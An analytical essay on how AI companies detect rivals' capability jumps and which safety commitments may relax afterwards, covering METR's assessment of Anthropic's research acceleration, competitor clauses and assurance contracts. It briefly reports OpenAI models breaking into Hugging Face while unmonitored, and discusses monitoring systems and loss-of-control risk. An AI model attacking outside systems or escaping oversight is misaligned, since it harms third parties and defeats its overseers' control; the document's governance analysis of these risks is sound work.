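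Kaplan's second objection is that a company can shift the number by changing how it trains a model or formats the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model gives zero probability to some ordinary text, so its loss is infinite, however capable it is otherwise. An auditor would spot that trick, but it is less clear how an auditor should judge a company that starts training its models to predict several tokens at once, which it might do for honest reasons. Even OpenAI's own series may be distorted. Mowshowitz mentions a change in how the company divides text into tokens, and the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the sudden acceleration is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

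The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) summarises Anthropic's argument that companies could also use the time under the limit to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues share this worry. If a company stores up methods that it isn't allowed to use, a thief can steal them, or the company can apply them all at once when the limit ends. The limit would then have helped cause the kind of jump that other companies' commitments have to survive.

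Pachocki had already acknowledged the first objection, along with the difficulty of comparing companies, the weak connection between loss and tests that call for action, and the fact that nobody knows how low loss can go. The objection about incentives is serious against a limit on loss but weak against using loss as a warning, since a warning doesn't stop anyone from training. Larsen and colleagues would welcome even a limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, and they think such a party could easily build a shared set of test text. But they doubt a limit would be enough, because today's raw models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

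Kaplan instead proposed combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others. Pachocki had also wanted "other measurements" alongside loss, so they disagree mainly about how heavily to weigh loss. A mix would have caught both o3 and the acceleration of 2026. But anyone using a mix has to decide beforehand what to do when the measures conflict, as they did for GPT-4.5, or each company will rely on whichever measure suits it.

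### "Double the rate of progress"

A company whose models speed up its own research may soon pull far ahead, so faster research could be an early sign of a jump. But the obvious measures of research speed, code output and staff surveys, are poor. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the staff survey was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research.

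Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for such an acceleration, which version 3.0 measured against the pace of 2018 to 2024. Version 3.1 followed on 2 April 2026, and after two more revisions version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. Or progress could show "dramatic acceleration", which requires all of the following:

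- Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in overall capabilities.
- The new rate is double what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
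- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If compute and efficiency each tripled in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, a year at double the rate would bring a gain of about 9 × 9, or 81 times. Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

The newer baseline is more relevant than the pace of 2018 to 2024, but outsiders can't check it without the company's private records, and it can change. Suppose a company's index rose by 10 points a year until better methods, developed without AI's help, raised the pace to 15 for three generations of models. Doubling the new baseline would require 30 points a year, three times the original pace, while rivals watching for a doubling of the original pace would look for only 20.

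### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside check of such a threshold so far. Anthropic had invited METR's researchers to examine internal data and interview staff. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October and included about fifteen interviews.

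METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On AECI, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the multiple was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

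These results can't settle whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of exactly 2, because the confidence interval extends well to either side of it. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. But Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, read the assessment and the policy and thought the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

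METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not weigh it for themselves. Anthropic's reason was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is legitimate. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing more about rivals usually made disaster more likely. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so other companies learned that Anthropic had sped up without learning how.

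But redaction had also made an earlier public statement misleading. Anthropic's public risk report of August had put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although the company thought its central estimate, just under 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR used the private figures to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator. Readers of the public report could not have known that the estimate was so close to 2, and only an evaluator with access to both versions could have found out.

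### Met on expected progress

Anthropic announced in its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the prospectus with the safety documents. In the 26 October version, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened once and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed in current models.

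One day earlier, the system card (the published safety assessment) for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that Anthropic did not consider this model, its newest, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns one model, while the filing concerns the company's rate of progress, and the policy counts a doubling even if Anthropic only expects it. The card also said that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, so the determination must rest on acceleration.

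A good reason to count expected progress is that benchmark scores reveal a faster trend only months after the research behind it, so a company that waits for proof will act late. Anthropic had also run out of good direct tests, because its best tests of research tasks had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document.

The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot check an expectation. As Zinner points out, the filing names no future model and gives neither a size nor a date for the acceleration, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the redacted material. Anthropic had little obvious reason to exaggerate, since the finding invites scrutiny, but a company would have a strong incentive to exaggerate if expecting a rival to leap ahead allowed it to relax its safeguards.

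The wording also leaves a gap in the policy. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The determination of 10 November names no such model, so it may not trigger this requirement. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. It would be odd if meeting the threshold on the basis of an expectation brought less outside review than meeting it with a finished model.

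Suppose a rival had promised to act once Anthropic's research doubled in speed. The rival could have chosen any of three dates as the trigger: 15 July, when METR thought a crossing plausible; 5 November, when METR published its estimate; or 10 November, when Anthropic announced its determination. It could also have cited the August report or the system card as evidence that nothing had happened yet. A commitment with this kind of trigger has to name the document that counts and the person who decides.

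### How often would an alarm be right?

Even a fairly accurate test, applied honestly, will often raise false alarms if real jumps are uncommon. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has made a jump, and a test detects 90 percent of real jumps but also raises an alarm in 15 percent of cases without one. In 1,000 such cases, there will be 100 jumps, and the test will detect 90 of them. It will also raise 135 false alarms in the other 900 cases. Only 90 of the 225 alarms, or 40 percent, will be correct.

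A second, equally accurate test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Both tests fire for 81 of the 100 real jumps and for about 20 of the 900 cases without one, so when both fire, a jump has occurred 80 percent of the time.

| What counts as an alarm | Share of real jumps detected | Share of other cases with a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
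| One test fires | 90% | 15% | 40% |
| At least one of two tests fires | 99% | 28% | 28% |
| Both tests fire | 81% | 2% | 80% |

Requiring both tests nearly doubles the number of missed jumps, from 10 to 19 in 100. How often an alarm is right also depends on how common jumps are. An alarm from a single test would be right only 11 percent of the time if the chance of a jump were 2 percent, and 72 percent of the time if the chance were 30 percent.

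The weakest assumption is that the two tests are independent. If the second test just repeats the first one's result half the time, because both draw on the same data, then when both raise an alarm, they are right only 52 percent of the time. Two capability indexes built from the same benchmarks would therefore be a poor pair. It would be better to combine pretraining loss with an outside tester's trial of the finished model, since different people would be measuring different things.

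A company must also name its tests in advance. Otherwise, managers who wanted to relax its safety commitments could keep running tests until one appeared to justify it. With five independent tests of this quality, at least one would give a false alarm 56 percent of the time when the rival had done nothing unusual.

How sure a company needs to be that a rival's capability has jumped depends on how it plans to respond. A response makes sense if the chance that the alarm is right, multiplied by the loss the response would prevent, exceeds the chance that the alarm is wrong, multiplied by the loss a needless response would cause. If the alarm has a 40 percent chance of being right, the loss prevented has to be more than one and a half times the loss caused. At 80 percent, it has to be more than a quarter. A single alarm therefore justifies small steps that are easy to reverse, such as testing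 the rival's model, moving a few engineers to an unfinished safeguard or calling a board meeting. It doesn't justify anything the company couldn't take back, and in particular any loosening of a safeguard, because six in ten such alarms would be false.

The company can then set a fixed period for the second test to confirm the jump. If the test doesn't indicate a jump in that time, the chance of one falls to about 7 percent, lower than before the first alarm. The provisional steps should then lapse unless somebody makes a new case for them. Without an automatic end, a temporary response to a false alarm could easily become permanent.

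How long provisional steps should last depends on what the second test has to examine. Outsiders can start testing a publicly released model on release day, so two or three weeks may be enough. A suspected leap inside a rival company takes far longer to confirm, if the rival cooperates at all. METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the company's help, and published its findings almost four months after the date when it thought the threshold might already have been crossed. A company that suspects a hidden jump should therefore choose provisional steps it can sustain for several months.

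## What should change after the jump, and what should stay fixed?

A company with good evidence that a rival has jumped ahead has to decide which of its promises still apply in full. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published part of their answer in advance, and they differ a good deal.

### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI may do this only if it:

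- has rigorously confirmed that this is what happened,
- judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The adjustment covers only the affected capability area, so a rival's poorly protected biology model would not justify weaker protection against cyberattacks. Fortune (2025) took the clause to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause allows this only if the rival's model is poorly protected and OpenAI protects its own model better.

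OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and an adjustment has no end date. The condition about overall risk compares the risk after an adjustment with the risk just before it, when the rival's model already existed. Several adjustments in a row could therefore each meet this condition and still add up to a large increase in risk.

A less noticeable provision may matter more than the competitor clause. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards for an ordinary release, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including how well other developers have protected comparable models. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a rival without anyone invoking the competitor clause, and so without any public acknowledgement.

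The clause still appears to be in force. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework, but no replacement had appeared by early December. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level before the update, and OpenAI classified it under the existing framework.

The OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework, the company's separate document for its legal duties, contains no competitor clause. Under this framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk until further safeguards have reduced that risk.

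### The case Anthropic's promises leave out

Anthropic's policy contains three promises that depend on competitors. The two strongest concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The last row of this table is not in Anthropic's list.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
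| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it has done so |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which it could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Anthropic is in a close race, and at least one competitor is careless | Nothing specific | Only if it chooses to |

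The omission is surprising because Anthropic rewrote its policy to prepare for a race against careless competitors. It also matters a great deal after a capability jump. If Anthropic is holding back a model because it has a clear lead, and a careless rival suddenly catches up, Anthropic's duty to delay ends just when the race becomes most dangerous.

The promise to match careful competitors no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. If four competitors are close to the threshold, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of showing that its safety measures are strong, there is only a 41 percent chance that all four will do so. It is also unclear whether the two stronger promises apply yet, because Anthropic named no model when it announced in November 2026 that it had met the research threshold.

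In a close race with a careless rival, Anthropic's unconditional promises remain, including its existing protection against biological and chemical weapons. The company also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations its list doesn't cover. Otherwise it relies on its risk reports, the regular public assessments of its models. If Anthropic thinks AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain four things:

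- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors',
- how that comparison affected its assessment,
- what benefits come from continuing, and
- what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

If Anthropic's argument that its own contribution is small plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve it alone. Requiring both approvals is valuable because neither body manages day-to-day competition with rivals. But Anthropic itself decides whether the argument played a major role. The two bodies also approve a periodic report, and a new model can come out between reports. The policy requires a separate published analysis when a newly released model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, but it doesn't clearly require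 the board and the Trust to approve that analysis before the release.

Anthropic's promise to copy better safeguards can raise its standards when a rival behaves well, and Williams and Freund encourage other companies to adopt it. A company could combine this promise with a clause like OpenAI's, which lets it lower its standards when a rival behaves badly. If a careful rival jumped ahead, the promise would give Anthropic a reason to improve its safeguards just when it was also under pressure to launch.

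### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider rivals' models whenever it judges whether a release's misuse risk is acceptable, and has no separate competitor clause. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. It doesn't promise to announce when it has used this reasoning or to stay safer than the rival. For security, it may accept protection that only matches what others apply to models of similar capability.

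Google is more cautious about models that might act against their developer's wishes. The factors it lists for assessing that risk don't include rivals' models, although Google may still match its rivals' security. The list only gives examples, so it doesn't prohibit Google from considering rivals' models, but leaving them out is sensible, as the arithmetic below shows.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the GovAI team, calls the new version an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement. Google doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree. This matters more in a framework with open-ended comparisons than in one with fixed rules, because someone has to decide how much a rival's carelessness excuses.

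A framework can depend on rivals even if it never mentions them. Meta's original 2025 framework reserved its highest threshold for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. Once a rival releases an equally capable model, neither model is unique, so a threshold worded this way can stop applying without anyone changing it. OpenAI avoids this problem by using the tools of 2021 as its comparison. In April 2026 Meta introduced a successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta describes it as significantly updated and more rigorous in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

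xAI's safety framework is one of twelve that METR lists. If the Future of Life Institute's reviewers are right that it doesn't tie thresholds to release decisions, xAI hardly needs a competitor clause, because its framework contains little that a rival's jump would make it want to relax.

### When does a second dangerous model add little?

Anthropic defines a marginal-risk analysis as an argument that its own systems matter less given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The strength of such an argument depends on how the harm would happen.

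The argument that a second poorly protected model may add little risk is most convincing for misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a weapon will look for the easiest model to exploit. Suppose an attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting past the safeguards of each of two models. If any trick that works on one also works on the other, the second model adds nothing to the attacker's chances. But if the chances are independent, an attacker who tries both succeeds 51 percent of the time, so the second model adds 21 percentage points.

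This reasoning fails when attackers don't know which model is weakest or can't run it. Two models may also be good at different parts of a task, so an attacker could do more with both than with either alone. And two models past the same threshold can differ greatly in ability, so a company with the stronger model can't assume that the weaker one already makes the same harm possible.

How much a rival's weak security reduces a company's own risk of having its model weights stolen depends on the thief. A gang that wants any capable model will steal the least protected one, but a government may want the best model, or several. Against such a government, a rival's weak security does little to protect a company that lowers its own.

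Loss of control is different because the risk doesn't depend on anyone choosing which system to use. If each of two systems has an independent 2 percent chance of escaping human control and causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96 percent. The second system adds 1.96 percentage points, almost as much as the first. With five such systems, the chance is 9.6 percent. A rival's carelessness therefore gives a company almost no reason to relax its own precautions against loss of control.

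If other systems already create a chance p of catastrophe, a new system with an independent chance q of causing one adds q(1 − p) to the total risk. This is much smaller than q only when p is close to 1. Even if p were 50 percent, a system with a 2 percent risk would add one percentage point.

The 3.96 percent figure assumes that the two risks are independent, and the true total could be lower or higher. Two companies that use similar training methods may build the same flaw into their models, and if both models would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the total risk stays at 2 percent. The total could exceed 3.96 percent if, for instance, one system that had escaped control helped another escape. A well-controlled system might instead lower the risk by helping people catch a dangerous one. Nobody knows which of these effects is largest, so a company shouldn't assume the most convenient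 one applies.

OpenAI's competitor clause covers AI self-improvement as well as weapons and cyberattacks, although the danger from self-improvement comes partly from OpenAI losing control of its own model. Any adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk. That condition should rule out most relaxations for self-improvement if OpenAI applies it honestly, but limiting the clause to misuse would be simpler.

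Marginal risk has another flaw, which applies even to misuse. In the earlier example, one unfiltered model creates a 4 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and a second raises it to 4.5 in 1,000. Each company can truthfully argue that its model adds only 0.5 in 1,000, because the other company's model is already unfiltered. Those two contributions total 1 in 1,000, and neither company takes responsibility for the other 3.5. Each company may decide that a filter isn't worth the expense, although filtering both models would remove the full 4.5 in 1,000 risk.

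The word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition therefore matters, because the risk a rival adds isn't unavoidable if the rival is following Anthropic's example. Suppose removing a filter directly adds 0.5 in 1,000, but also creates a one-in-five chance that another company will remove its own safeguards and add 3 in 1,000. The indirect effect averages 0.6 in 1,000, which more than doubles the harm of the decision. When Anthropic revised its policy, Williams and Freund worried that other companies could use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anyone approving a marginal-risk analysis should ask for at least a rough estimate of this effect.

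### Safer than the rival, but how safe?

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival sets no absolute minimum. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and a company scoring 80 had promised to stay at least 10 percent above a rival. If the rival scores 40, the company could lower its score to 44 and still keep its promise. A floor would limit the drop by setting in advance a minimum level of safeguards that no rival's action can relax.

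| Rule | Rival at 40 | Rival at 20 | Rival at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay 10 percent above the rival | 44 | 22 | 0 |
| Match the rival | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Never fall below 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The last column is realistic, because a developer that publishes the weights of an unfiltered model offers no protection. Ten percent more than no protection is still no protection, so a company can meet a standard of being 10 percent safer than that developer without doing anything.

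The rule can also lower standards repeatedly. Suppose the rival always provides half as much protection as the company, because it wants to be the cheaper of the two. When the company falls from 80 to 44, the rival falls to 22. The company may then fall to 24, and after one more round to 13, while keeping its promise and staying safer than its rival throughout. With a floor of 60, the company stops at 60 and the rival at 30.

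Safeguards can't all be measured on one scale, so a company with a better filter but weaker security than its rival can call itself more protective by choosing what to compare. A useful floor therefore has to specify particular protections or results. Anthropic has at least one such floor. It promises that, whatever competitors do, it will keep filters against biological and chemical weapons that are at least as robust as its first generation of classifiers, along with access controls and security measures.

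This floor doesn't depend on rivals, but it can still become outdated. As attackers improve, a filter as robust as the original may stop fewer of them each year. Anthropic expects to keep its models from significantly helping small groups of attackers, but says it can't guarantee this. The floor also rises only a little as models become more dangerous. For a model that could help a well-funded team create a new kind of weapon, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more kinds of requests. It recommends that the industry go much further and stop even well-resourced groups, but doesn't commit to doing so alone.

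A company can make a floor last longer by specifying a result, such as how many days of expert effort it must take to get past a filter, and retesting whenever attackers' methods improve. It also needs a definite consequence for failing to meet the floor, such as withdrawing the affected service until the protection works again. Williams and Freund noted that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy left it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not keep even its unconditional promises. Anthropic later said it would strongly consider a pause in other situations, which helps only a little.

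### Holding firm or staying in the race

People who want firm limits can argue that a careless rival will nearly always exist, so a promise that one such rival can loosen will seldom apply when it is needed. The company must also judge the rival's safeguards while under pressure to launch, usually with little information. A fixed limit removes the temptation to find the rival careless and the need to check its safeguards. For loss of control, the limit helps even if no one else adopts it, because the company's own caution lowers the total risk by nearly as much as it lowers the risk from the company's own systems.

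The opposing argument is that loosening safeguards to stay competitive can be less dangerous than withdrawing, because a careful company's customers may move to a careless one. Suppose the risk of misuse rises in proportion to how much people use a model, and a careful company and a careless one each have half the market. If everyone used the careful company's model, the yearly chance of catastrophe would be 1 percent, and if everyone used the careless company's, it would be 4 percent. The total is then 2.5 percent. If the careful company withdraws and all its customers move to the careless one, the total rises to 4 percent. If it instead keeps its half of the market by loosening its safeguards until its own figure is 2 percent, the total rises only to 3 percent.

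In this example, loosening the safeguards is better than leaving the market, but keeping them is better still if the company retains more than a third of the market, because the total then stays below 3 percent. If its share falls below a third, loosening them is safer. The dispute over misuse therefore depends partly on how many customers a safeguard drives away. A company that wants to loosen a safeguard should publish its estimate of that number, because it could justify almost anything by saying that it must stay competitive.

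The argument about customers is much weaker for dangers that arise during training or internal research. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face before the public could use them, so that risk didn't depend on market share. A careful company may still want to stay at the frontier to study new dangers and influence regulation, as Anthropic argues. Those goals are a reason to build a capable model, but they don't justify running it unmonitored.

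Supporters of adaptation have a stronger case when a fixed limit would leave defenders worse off. Suppose a careless rival releases a model that can find unknown software flaws, and a careful company has a similar model waiting for approval. If the company withholds its model from everyone, attackers can use the rival's while the people who maintain hospital and power systems lack a well-made tool for finding the flaws first. The company could give those defenders early access and still keep its filters for the general public. This would change who can use the model without weakening the company's safeguards against misuse.

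Both sides are therefore right about different parts of a commitment. Limits should be firmest on loss of control and irreversible harm, because a rival's conduct hardly changes the case for those limits. A company has more room to relax a limit when attackers could use another model instead and the company can quickly restore the limit.

### Which terms may move?

A company can apply this distinction before a jump by marking each term of its commitment as fixed or flexible. A reasonable division would be:

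| Term | After a rival's jump | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Target dates | May move, in either direction | A later date doesn't allow release before the safeguard is ready |
| Breadth of access | May widen or narrow | The company must be able to withdraw any access it adds |
| Choice of method | May change | The new method must do at least as well in the same tests |
| Floors | Stay or rise | No exception for rivals' conduct |
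| Disclosure | Stays | Genuine secrets may remain private |
| Outside review | Stays | It may become faster, but not optional |

Dates can change because they rest on forecasts, though a jump should usually make the deadlines for safety goals earlier. The rule on access excludes publishing a model's weights, because the company couldn't undo that.

OpenAI's new monitoring illustrates the difference between a method, which can change after a rival's jump, and a minimum standard, which should stay fixed. The system inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. After a rival's jump, OpenAI would have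 good reason to look for a detector that uses less computing power, since the current system uses so much, but no good reason to drop the 30-minute limit or leave some dangerous jobs unmonitored.

OpenAI's earlier approach shows why the coverage should be fixed too. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A floor that applies only to models the company already considers dangerous would have the same gap. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at or above a set level of capability.

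Disclosure is less of a burden than most safeguards, and it becomes more useful after a jump because outsiders then have more reason to suspect that standards are falling. A company's commitment to disclose its safeguards, and any departure from them, should therefore stay fixed. It need not cover details that would help competitors build stronger models, since publishing those could make the race worse. Anthropic already promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks they add little to the risks from other models, which prevents a favourable comparison from hiding the danger.

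Outside review is harder to keep because it takes time. When Anthropic's policy requires a full review, the reviewer receives the risk report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment. The board may therefore decide before the reviewer has finished, though Anthropic hopes to reverse the order. Thirty days is a long time after a rival's launch. The company could ask the reviewer for a short opinion within a few days, only on whether the facts support relaxing the commitment, and get the full review later.

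Relying on a marginal-risk argument doesn't by itself currently require Anthropic to get an outside review, although the Trust can ask for one. Requiring a review every time would add an independent check where the company's promises are weakest.

A company should not relax even its flexible terms indefinitely. OpenAI and Google set no end date for changes they make in response to a rival. Anthropic says it will try to ensure that "ongoing (as opposed to temporary) changes" to its protections don't significantly increase risk, but it doesn't say how long a temporary change can last. A company could instead make every relaxation expire after, say, 90 days. To renew it, managers would have to show that the rival's model is still available, poorly protected and capable of the same harm.

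Companies should measure added risk from the original commitment, not from the latest revision. Otherwise a company could make ten changes that each added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, call each one minor, and end up one percentage point higher. A limit on the total added risk would prevent this, but the company would need a consistent way to estimate such small risks, and nobody currently has a reliable one.

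An expiry date for relaxing a safeguard works only if the company can restore the safeguard. If it dismisses the team that maintained a filter, or lets the filter fall behind new kinds of attack, the old protection won't be ready when the relaxation expires. Until then, the company should keep the staff, continue testing the stronger safeguard, and run it on at least part of the traffic. This reduces the savings from relaxing it, so a company that expects to restore the safeguard within weeks may find it cheaper to leave it on.

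## Can companies make commitments that depend on one another?

A company that keeps its safeguards after a rival's jump bears the burden alone. It would have less reason to relax them if its rivals had also promised to keep theirs, but the first company to make that promise risks being the only one to do so.

An assurance contract removes the risk of being bound alone because it binds each party only once enough others have signed. Crowdfunding works this way. People pledge money to a project, and the website charges them only if the pledges reach a target. AI companies could sign a promise to slow down that takes effect only when their main competitors have signed it too.

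### When a signature is enough

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to slow down or race. The table gives one company's gain, and the other company faces the same choice.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The company slows down** | 4 | 1 |
| **The company races** | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Both companies would rather slow down together, which is worth 4 to each, than both race, which is worth 2 to each. Whether they can slow down together depends on what a company gains by racing against a rival that has slowed down.

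If that gain is 3, neither company wants to cheat, but each may still race for fear of slowing down alone. Without a contract, a company should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. An assurance contract removes this risk because it takes effect only if both companies sign. If both sign, they slow down and each gets 4. If the rival doesn't sign, the company races and gets 2, as it would have anyway. Nobody has to enforce the contract, since neither company can gain by breaking it.

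If racing against a slower rival brings 5, signing is still safe, but each company can then gain 1 by cheating, so the contract needs a way to detect cheating and a penalty for it. A company with a 50 percent chance of being caught will keep its word only if the penalty is more than 2.

The companies can also punish cheating by going back to racing. Suppose they receive these gains every month, and each month there is a 10 percent chance that the race ends for good. A company that cheats gains an extra 1 a month until its rival finds out, then loses 2 a month because both are racing. Cheating leaves the company worse off if the rival finds out within ten months. If the race has a 30 percent chance of ending each month, the rival must find out within three months to deter cheating.

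Late in a race, occasional studies like METR's eleven-week one at Anthropic would be too slow to deter cheating, but evaluators who work inside the company all the time might be fast enough.

Real companies may be in either situation, depending on what they promise. A company gains little by secretly breaking a promise to admit evaluators, but it might gain a great deal by secretly using AI to improve AI, especially if this could give it a permanent lead.

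### Who signs first?

If two companies each promise to slow down once the other has slowed down, each can end up waiting for the other, and both can keep racing without breaking their word. They can avoid this deadlock by making each promise depend on the other's signature instead. For example, both could agree to slow down on 1 March if both have signed by 1 February.

Companies may still hold back if signing itself brings legal fees and bad publicity. In the first game, if these lower a company's payoff by 0.2, signing is worthwhile only when the rival is more than 10 percent likely to sign. If they lower it by 1, the rival must be more than 50 percent likely to sign. A company that expects nobody else to sign will therefore not sign either, which gives the others a reason not to sign.

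In a larger group, each company may hope to be the one left out. Suppose four companies each get a payoff of 2 from racing. A contract among them takes effect once three have signed, and then gives each signatory 4 and the company outside 5. Each company waits for the other three to sign, so nobody signs. Requiring all four signatures solves this problem, because a company that refuses then gets only 2. But it also lets any company that prefers racing to the agreement block it.

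In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI companies to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to a lack of assurance, because no company could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei argues instead that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. If Amodei is right, Anthropic would have had little reason to sign even a perfect assurance contract.

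By mid-2026 Anthropic was more willing. Felstead reports that the company's research institute wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". This is only a forecast, and because it depends on what the others do, it could lead to the deadlock described above. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but left these questions to later talks with policymakers, researchers and other companies.

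### OpenAI's promise to step aside

The oldest promise of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, could become a race with no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI said it would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

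This commitment is the reverse of the competitor clause in OpenAI's later safety policy, which lets the company relax its own requirements when a careless rival gets ahead. It required nothing from anyone else, so it was not an assurance contract. It also left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was close to AGI, safe, and shared its values. Few companies would conclude that their fiercest competitor met those conditions, and OpenAI is not known to have said that any rival did.

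In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left this promise out, according to Euronews (2026). Altman had recently written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. Someone who believes this has a reason to reject the old promise, because helping the leader would concentrate power further. The charter itself may remain public, since OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company to publish it.

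### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

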